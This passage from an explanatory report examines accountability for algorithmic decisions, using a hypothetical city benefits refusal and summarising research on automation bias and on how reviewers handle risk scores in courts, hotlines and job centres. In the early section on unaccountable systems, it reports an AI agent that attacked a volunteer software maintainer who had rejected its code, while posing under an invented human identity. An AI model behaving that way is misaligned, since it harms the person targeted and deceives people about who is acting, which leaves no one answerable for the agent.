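- **Many hands.** An employer sent the payroll record, the supplier wrote the matching software, the analyst switched it on and the caseworker signed the refusal. Each can truthfully say that others were involved.
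- **Bugs.** An official puts the false match down to a glitch, as if software faults were unavoidable and nobody had to answer for them.
- **Blaming the computer.** The helpline tells her that "the system" stopped her payment.
- **Ownership without liability.** The supplier keeps its rights over the software, but its contract disclaims responsibility for what the software does.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member, or each person according to their contribution. A court that fines the city holds the whole organisation to account, so it doesn't have to work out who did what. But the fine comes out of public money, and the analyst may never hear about it. Bovens considers judging each person's contribution far more adequate morally. The forum then has to work out what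 each person did, perhaps years later, when the analyst who chose to match people by name has left.

Nguyen and colleagues think some arrangements leave nobody who could explain what a system did, accept judgement and bear the consequences, however hard people try. They examine OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One such agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. This is a serious gap, but Nguyen and colleagues accept that a different arrangement could close it. For example, a platform could refuse agents that have no registered operator. Similarly, the city's council could make the head of benefits answer for the hold, starting next month.

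### Reviewable decisions

The reviewability proposal from Cobbe and colleagues is meant to give forums the records they need. It draws on English administrative law, in which judges usually ask whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether it was the best decision. For example, officials must consider all relevant information and not rely on incorrect facts. A judge could apply these rules to the cleaner's refusal without understanding how the model calculates a score. The payroll record and evidence that it belongs to someone else would be enough.

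Cobbe and colleagues group their twelve steps into four stages, each with its own records.

| Stage | Records | What they could reveal about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, impact assessments, contracts, checks on suppliers | Who decided that a flag should stop a payment, and whether anyone considered rent |
| Model building | Origin of the data, options chosen and rejected, test results | Why the software matches people by name and birthday |
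| Decision-making | Inputs and outputs, what staff saw and did, what happened next | The false match, the caseworker's screen and the letter |
| Investigation | Audits, findings, repairs, disclosures | Whether anyone had reported the fault before |

The records have to cover what staff actually do, because manuals often describe something else. But recording everything would make the records hard to use. If the city logged 200 items for each claim, it would add two million entries a month, and a tribunal could easily miss the one that matters. Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant to the particular forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

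Record-keeping also changes how people work. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Automatic records existed in 87% of their organisations, but only 11% of respondents reported an outside query or challenge about them. Twenty-three said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and described their own workplaces, so the survey is better evidence that these things happen than of how often they do. The results suggest that many organisations keep plenty of records that few outsiders ask to see.

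### Supply chains

A city that keeps perfect records may still know little about its supplier's software. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes products that depend on services that other companies run and keep changing. Even a home thermostat may use a national weather service, which takes readings from other people's thermometers. Typically no single company controls the whole chain, and each may see only one or two steps along it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon". It undermines risk assessment because often nobody knows both how a service works and what customers use it for.

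Several companies in a chain can each give a language model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that shapes the model's answers. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each company can see only the instructions it added.

Suppose the city's supplier rents its name-matching from another company, which one night starts treating "Jon" and "John" as the same name. False payroll matches rise from 60 to 90 a month. The matching company doesn't know that a match can stop someone's rent money, and the city notices more flags but can't tell why. Researchers have theorised about such chains more than they have documented them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) tries to fill that gap.

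Cobbe, Veale and Singh find that suppliers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming liability for its use. This is a modern form of Nissenbaum's fourth barrier to accountability, ownership without liability. Lawmakers are beginning to respond. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to makers of defective software and components.

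*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria can point to different parties. The matching company caused the 30 extra false matches, but the city knows how a match affects a household. The city can also stop a match from holding up a payment, even if it doesn't understand the matching service. The city should therefore answer for the hold, and the company should answer for changing the service without warning.

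### Tracking and tracing

A system can have a named responsible party without being under anyone's control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control, which they developed in the debate on autonomous weapons.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. It meets the tracing condition if people can trace each outcome to at least one person who helped design or operate the system and was able to understand and influence it. A signature alone isn't enough, so the caseworker who signed the cleaner's refusal without seeing the payroll record doesn't qualify.

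The city's matching rule passes tracing because the analyst understands it and could change it in an afternoon. It fails tracking because the city wants to stop improper payments without harming people entitled to their money, and the software stops the cleaner's payment even though her address differs from the warehouse worker's. A system can also track the city's reasons but fail tracing. Suppose the city has an old model that handles false matches and hardship well, but the supplier has closed and nobody left understands the software. Claimants may notice no problem until the benefit rules change and nobody can adapt the model.

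Tracking is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses cases where reasons don't settle what to do. The city has reasons both to prevent improper payments and to avoid delays, and thresholds that produce 250, 500 or 1,000 flags each respond to both. The tracking condition can rule out a system that ignores late rent altogether, but it doesn't determine which of these thresholds to use. The condition also refers to the reasons of designers and deployers, so the cleaner's interests count only if officials care about them, or if "relevant moral reasons" includes reasons officials ought to have. Including those reasons protects her better, but somebody then has to decide what they are.

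### Seeing a system and governing it

Records and traceable decisions help only people who can use them. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the assumption that seeing inside a system makes it possible to govern it. They point out that exposure may not change companies such as data brokers, because shame doesn't threaten their business. Disclosure can also shift the work of oversight onto individuals with little time or expertise. Even full access may not produce understanding. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers could inspect the whole system but couldn't say exactly where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining how a system's people, data and software work together, instead of only its code.

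The objection holds for the city. If officials published the matching rule tomorrow, the cleaner could read why her payment stopped, but only the analyst could change the rule. The objection is weaker against reviewability, because Cobbe and colleagues cite the same paper to support looking beyond the model. They also concede that transparency achieves little without real mechanisms of accountability and control. Johnson likewise argues that the debate has focused too much on opaque algorithms and too little on accountability as a social practice, with actors, forums and shared norms.

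*Transparent to whom* goes further and concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. But Bovens describes a case in which school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports online, where parents could compare schools. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to explain themselves in public. The possibility of an audience may therefore be enough to change behaviour. This may not apply to the cleaner's case, because she can't claim her benefit from another city the way parents can move a child to another school.

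### Answering after the harm

A forum that questions officials in June is too late to help the cleaner pay rent in March. Bovens accepts that accountability looks backwards, but he treats it as one form of control, alongside orders, laws and financial incentives that direct conduct in advance. On this view, a forum can exercise some control without the power to give orders. The ombudsman can only criticise the city's letters, but Bovens thinks that ombudsmen without formal sanctions can still be very effective at securing redress.

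His reply to the charge is that people change their behaviour when they expect to be questioned. Suppose fixing the matching rule would cost the head of benefits £2,000 in staff time, and he would lose £10,000 from his budget if an auditor found the fault. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that an auditor will find it, his expected loss is £1,000 and he has little financial reason to act. At 30%, his expected loss is £3,000, so he fixes the rule even if the auditor never comes. This reply works only for faults officials know about, so it doesn't cover false matches caused by a change in how "Jon" and "John" are matched that nobody told the city about.

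Officials can also account for a decision before they make it. Bovens notes that parliamentary committees can make ministers justify their positions before negotiating in Brussels, and change any that are unconvincing. Similarly, the head of benefits could defend a new threshold to the audit committee before it takes effect. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends deciding before launch who will be responsible for validation, approval, incidents and redress. This makes it harder for officials to pass a complaint to one another, but the people named still need the authority to fix what goes wrong.

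If the prospect of a hearing prevents harm, officials should improve their conduct before the hearing takes place. Suppose 40 cities use the same system to hold benefit payments automatically, and each publishes monthly figures on held payments and false matches. After six months, a lottery selects 20 of them. Their heads of benefits learn that in another six months they must explain the figures to a national auditor, who can suspend the automatic holds. The other 20 learn that they will have no hearing, and they keep publishing. Outside inspectors recheck a random sample of held payments in every city, so nobody can improve the results by editing records. Accountability theory predicts that wrongful holds will fall further in the selected cities during the months before the hearing. If they fall only after the auditor orders changes, accountability can correct this harm but doesn't prevent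 it. If they fall equally in both groups from the day the figures appear, publication is enough without a hearing.

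## Controlled experiments on people who review machine outputs

An auditor can question a caseworker about a bad refusal, but this prevents little harm if reviewers can't tell bad outputs from good ones. Experimenters can measure how well people tell them apart, because they know which outputs are wrong and can compare people who see the machine's answer with people who don't.

### The ironies of automation

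Well before benefit offices used AI, the psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to check the machine's work. Operators lose skill because they rarely practise the job, and hardly anyone can keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. When the machine fails, the plant is often behaving strangely, so operators need more skill than they did before automation, even though theirs has faded.

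Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people monitor an automated aid in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched for gauges that entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Skitka warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

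Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked an average of 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Overlooking a problem because the machine did is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias. The students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain their errors.

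Aviation Today (2000) described the results as cause for alarm about cockpit design. But students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall (88.67 out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it) because the aid was usually right.

Skitka's averages also show that the students barely improved on the aid, although it helped them considerably. They responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events where the aid failed, or 47%, but got about 6% of the other events wrong. If the software had carried out the aid's instructions by itself, it would have made 12 errors in 100 events, compared with 11.3 with the students in charge.

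These students had the power to ignore the aid and all the information they needed to do so. Similarly, if the city put the cleaner's payroll record on the caseworker's screen, he could spot the false match but might still follow the flag.

### Risk scores and stereotypes

Judges who see a risk score have no equivalent of the students' always-correct gauges, because nobody knows yet what the defendant will do. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A randomly chosen group of participants also saw a model's predictions.

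The model was mediocre, giving a defendant who broke the terms of release a higher risk score than one who didn't 67% of the time. Participants who saw its predictions still did worse than the model alone. They also judged their own accuracy poorly, since the more confident participants tended to be less accurate.

The model didn't use race, but participants could see each defendant's race. When a score suggested a higher risk than people would otherwise have estimated, it raised their estimates 25.9% more for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score indicated when the defendant was Black. Race can therefore affect decisions even when the model doesn't use it. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting scores for bail and loan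 decisions, and people still used the scores in a biased way.

A score can also change what people care about. In a later experiment on government loans, Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score made people more cautious about risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Similarly, a caseworker who sees a fraud score on every file could worry more about fraud and less about whether applicants can pay their rent, without anyone at city hall having decided on that change in priorities.

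The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for similar effects in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction about a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some heard that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, called selective adherence, also appeared with the expert's advice.

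The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore stronger for the general public than for officials.

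### When people improve on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it expressed differences in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). A g of −0.23 means, roughly, that a typical result from the combination would beat only 41% of the results from the better one alone.

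This average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The person had the final say in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the machine.

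One experiment compared two tasks using the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is better than either alone.

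In the bird task, errors fell from 27 to 10 per 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 wrong answers. In the hotel review task, errors rose from 27 to 31 per 100, so people must have changed at least 4 of the 73 right answers to wrong ones.

| Task | Machine's errors per 100 | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors per 100 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation | 12 | 47% | 6% | 11 |
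| Fake hotel reviews | 27 | Unknown | At least 5% | 31 |
| Bird photographs | 27 | At least 63% | Unknown | 10 |

The results clearly favour human review only for the bird photographs. A caseworker's job is probably more like identifying birds if he has the payroll record and the cleaner's phone number, because he then knows things the model doesn't. If he has only the words "undeclared income", he has to guess, and the job is probably closer to spotting fake reviews.

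Requiring a person and a machine together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding test, and it isn't always the right one. An office may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is more accurate, and the law may forbid letting the software decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the combination with people alone is useful in such cases. By that standard, the experiments show a clear benefit from giving people the machine's output, but they provide much weaker support for the belief that a person will catch the machine's mistakes.

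### Experiments with newer models

Few of the systems in the 2024 analysis were generative AI, which produces text or images on request. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This loss looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

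Experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task had better results on both comparisons. In the city, for example, software could collect the records while the caseworker phones the claimant and decides whether the records belong to her. This evidence is suggestive, because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, although a second AI agent checked more.

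The new analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it mostly covers models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones. The 2024 results suggest that if AI becomes better than people at more tasks, having a person check every decision will reduce accuracy more often.

Krass (2025) interviewed the economist Alex Moehring about two working papers on why pairing people with AI often produces no measurable gain. In an online fact-checking experiment, Moehring and two co-authors found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. That policy would be risky for the city's refusals, because a false payroll match can make the model very confident that the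 cleaner has a second job, and her file might then never reach a caseworker.

### Do professionals correct a discriminatory system?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on this question, with professionals instead of online workers (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

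Gaudeul and colleagues gave 460 of the professionals no help. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both groups with a model which kind they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since the professionals followed both models equally often and rated them equally fair. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The table shows what they lost as a result.

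| Average result per chosen applicant | No AI | Generic model | If they had followed it | Fair model | If they had followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid on a loan of 100 points | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Sums done by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The models still influenced whom the professionals chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and it became a bias against women among male professionals who used the generic model. The generic model also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair model didn't remove the German professionals' existing bias against Italians.

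Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored the generic model too often to benefit from its accuracy, but followed it often enough that some of its bias carried over into their decisions.

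Ignoring advice at random is a poor form of review because the reviewer overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate. By the condition for useful review set out earlier, this reduces errors only if more than half of the outputs are wrong. That is true of the city's flags but not of a reasonably accurate hiring model.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this for people who have no particular reason to prevent discrimination. These professionals earned money for picking good performers, the generic model was the better guide to performance, and nobody was going to check their choices for bias. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done if correcting bias had been part of their job.

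Thirteen of the professionals gave interviews afterwards. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. This fits the sociological view that reviewers do what their organisation rewards.

### Which remedies work

Researchers have tried many ways to make people better reviewers. The table compares the remedies they have measured most directly.

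| Remedy | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training about omission and commission errors | 144 students | 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions followed, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training; no clear effect on missed events |
| Training that they must verify every instruction | Same experiment | 3.31 followed, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, too small a difference to rule out chance |
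| The word "Verify" beside each instruction | Same experiment | None found |
| A second person | Same experiment | None found |
| Explanations of the output | 300 online workers | No clear gain in accuracy |
| Deciding first, waiting, or asking to see the output | 199 online workers | Less over-reliance than with explanations alone |
| Accountability imposed by the experimenters | Airline pilots | No significant effect |

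The first four results come from Skitka's second experiment, which used the same flight simulation. Training about the errors people make was the only remedy that helped, perhaps because it gave students a specific mistake to look for. Students who had this training followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% of those in the group that had only the ordinary training. Adding a second person did not help, which should concern any office that wants two signatures on each refusal, because each signer may rely on the other to check.

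*Explanations* are a heavily researched remedy, but the results have been weak. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who received predictions with and without explanations. The predictions helped, but adding explanations made no clear difference. The 2024 meta-analysis didn't find a significant effect either. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained itself, but this too compares different experiments. An explanation can also make a wrong answer look reasonable, as "undeclared income" does for the cleaner's flag. Showing the caseworker the two addresses would be more useful, because he could check whether they match.

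Making people think first has better support. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three designs in which participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, waited for it, or had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most, so a city that adopts one should expect complaints from its caseworkers. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants first made their own prediction about each of 50 defendants. For one group, software then showed the risk score only when it was likely to be more accurate than the participant, which worked better than always showing it. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) made users click an extra button to see a language model's answer on some topics. They opened those answers less often, with little effect on their accuracy,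 but they also opened answers less often on topics without the button.

*Planting known errors* among the files lets a manager measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch. Airport security software already does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. There seems to be no comparable experiment on people who review decisions about benefits, loans or jobs, so we don't know how much it would help them, but the measurement alone would be useful to the city. If managers gave each caseworker five invented false matches a month, they would have 300 test results after a year, enough to estimate the share of false matches the team catches to within about six percentage points. The invented files would have to stay out of the payment system.

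*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier research which found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. This tentative finding suggests that giving people more time should help, but it is weaker evidence than a measured reduction in errors would be.

*Accountability* has mixed results. The same review reports that people relied less on automation when they had to answer to others. But when Skitka's research group held airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, the pilots did not perform significantly differently. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions.

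What people are held accountable for probably also matters. The caseworkers would have a reason to look for errors if their manager asked them to show how they had checked the payroll match, rather than counting their refusals.

### What a short task leaves out

In the experiment on explanations, participants typically made 60 predictions in 18 minutes, or one every 18 seconds. Green and Chen's participants took 20 minutes on average. The city's caseworkers have more than an hour for each file and handle about 1,200 files a year.

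Reviewers in the experiments also can't collect new evidence, although the ability to do so is one of the best reasons to have a reviewer. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their models to the facts that the professionals could see, which makes the comparison fair. But a caseworker can phone the cleaner, ask for a letter from her employer and find out that she has never worked in a warehouse. Experiments that rule this out probably underestimate what a well-equipped reviewer can do.

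Experiments may overestimate how well a tired reviewer performs. Bainbridge's operators lost their skills over months, and an 18-minute task is too short to show that kind of loss. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines whether experiments measure how people change as they keep using an algorithm, and whether researchers randomise single decisions, individual decision-makers or whole groups. Suppose researchers hid the risk score on a random half of a caseworker's files. If seeing scores on the other half had taught him to skim every file, the comparison would miss the harm. Randomising whole offices would avoid this problem, but it requires many more people.

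In the 2026 analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from Mechanical Turk may not carry over to professionals. Hired participants also have different motives from staff. Green and Chen paid a bonus of up to $2 for accurate predictions, and *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) covers how researchers should design such payments. A caseworker whose manager counts refusals has a reason to err in one particular direction, but no participant in these experiments worked under such a manager.

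Experimenters also know the right answer to every question, so they can score each decision. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed complained that at work they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Likewise, the city's caseworker will find out that he was wrong about the cleaner only if she appeals and someone tells him the result.

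## Field studies of reviewers working with live systems

Researchers who study real decisions rarely know which outputs were wrong, so they can't easily tell good overrides from bad ones. They had a chance to tell them apart at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave some families the wrong risk score.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

People phone the hotline when they suspect that a child is being neglected or abused, and a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, the worker also saw a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from official records on the family. The model predicted how likely each child was to be removed from the home and how likely someone was to call about the child again. The screen showed the highest score for any child in the family. If the score for risk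 of removal was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

The fault was in the live database queries, which sometimes returned zero instead of the real figure, so a family with a long history of contact with the county could look like it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

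The workers did use the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They were about as likely to investigate a call that should have been labelled mandatory when its displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the score was correct.

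These conditions suited human review unusually well because the fault corrupted the score but not the workers' other evidence. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still held the family's real history. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. A worker therefore didn't need to notice that the score was wrong, as long as she kept reading the records. The city caseworker reviewing the cleaner's file is worse off, because the only evidence he sees is "undeclared income", which comes from the same false match as the flag.

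The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of calls mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls with that label. Below the highest scores, they treated overrated families much like correctly rated ones. Failing to correct these scores can harm families by leading to unnecessary investigations.

The workers also corrected individual calls without discovering why the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found the fault if the tool had shown the figures behind each score, although they might also have trusted those figures and stopped checking the records.

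Recalculated scores are imperfect evidence because some facts, such as who the suspected abuser was, changed as a case developed. The recalculation therefore sometimes used information that nobody had at the time of the call. Investigators' later findings are better evidence. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, but for only 15% of the others.

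### Judges who overrule a risk score

Studies of American judges are less encouraging. In July 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide risk assessment for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25% out of jail or prison, or at least shorten their time there. If an offender scored low enough, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment.

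Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for being recommended for diversion from jail or prison, who differed in little except the recommendation. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people who received it. The overall imprisonment rate for the offences covered didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

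Many of these departures reflected leniency toward young offenders. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the tool rated young offenders as risky, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After judges began using the tool, young offenders' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. Not all of these overrides were bad predictions, because the judges were pursuing a goal that the tool left out. In the journal version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for the young.

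In the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges exercised their discretion more leniently for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same high score.

Bail judges are easier to assess because the law gives them a narrower job. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. These judges must release most defendants before trial while limiting missed court dates and new arrests, and may consider nothing else. A tool recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The tool recommended release far more often, so slightly over half of the overrides made the result harsher.

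Angelova and colleagues separated skill from strictness by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores instead. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges' choices than under the tool's. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

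The other 10% of judges made better decisions than the tool. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the tool about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups had information the tool lacked, but only the better judges used it well. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the tool ignored, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

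These findings seem to contradict the ones from Allegheny County because the two studies compared reviewers with different baselines. The call workers did better than a faulty score, but nobody tested whether they could beat one that was working as designed, as the judges had to. A reviewer can be a good safeguard against faults and still make a working tool's results worse. This follows from the earlier condition for useful review, since a fault raises the share of wrong outputs and so leaves reviewers more errors to correct and fewer correct outputs to spoil.

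### Polish job centres

Polish clerks hardly ever overrode the algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. It used 24 pieces of information about each person, some of them from an interview at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to a list, such as the 22 possible answers to what mainly kept someone from returning to work. The third category held about a third of job seekers, often people with a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

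In early figures cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks changed a job seeker's category in just under one case in 100. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Job seekers couldn't challenge the category or demand human review, so mistakes that clerks didn't correct usually stayed.

The clerks' acceptance didn't mean they thought highly of the tool. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. An employer who looked only at the override rate could easily have concluded that the algorithm was almost always right.

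The rate also doesn't capture some of what the clerks did. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, describes some clerks who let the computer decide, others who treated its result as one part of a wider assessment, and others who adjusted the category to what the job seeker wanted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, also found clerks working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk who chooses a different answer from the list of 22 may change the category without recording an override.

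Workarounds gave some clerks real control but created problems for others. If the city's caseworkers quietly changed an address to stop a false match, the cleaner would get her money, but the analyst's monthly count would include one fewer disputed match. Two job seekers with the same history could also get different help depending on which clerk interviewed them.

### Time, information, authority and incentives

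The reviewers in these studies worked under very different conditions.

| Reviewers | Time | Information besides the output | Authority | Pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call workers | Enough to look through the records | The call and the county's full records | Free to decide, except that turning down a "mandatory" call needs approval | The county can investigate only about 45% of calls |
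| Virginia judges | Risk result available from plea talks onwards | The facts of the case and the criminal record | Final say over the sentence | The legislature decides on reappointment every eight years |
| Bail judges | Hearings of under five minutes | A report on the charges, the defendant's record and where they live | Free to override for any reason | A legal duty to release most people but limit misconduct |
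| Polish clerks | Too little to consider cases in detail | An interview with the job seeker | A formal right to change the category | Fear of supervisors if someone questions a change |

Formal authority explains little about how often staff overrode these systems. The Polish clerks were allowed to override theirs but rarely did, while the Allegheny workers turned down about a third of the calls labelled mandatory, even though each refusal required a supervisor's approval. *How Context Matters*, which also examines the Polish system, groups the influences on frontline staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. These categories fit the comparison better than a theory about individual judgement would, because the clerks disliked the tool but still accepted its results.

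Giving reviewers extra information isn't enough either. The bail judges had a report with details the tool didn't use, but they generally decided before the hearing and asked the defendant nothing. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, had a caller on the line and records they knew how to read.

Incentives affect overrides because a recommendation changes who takes the blame. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. A low risk score shifts some of the blame away from the judge. This may explain why sentences fell overall after Virginia adopted its separate tool for sex offenders, even though the tool could only recommend longer sentences. Perhaps judges felt safer being lenient with people who had low scores.

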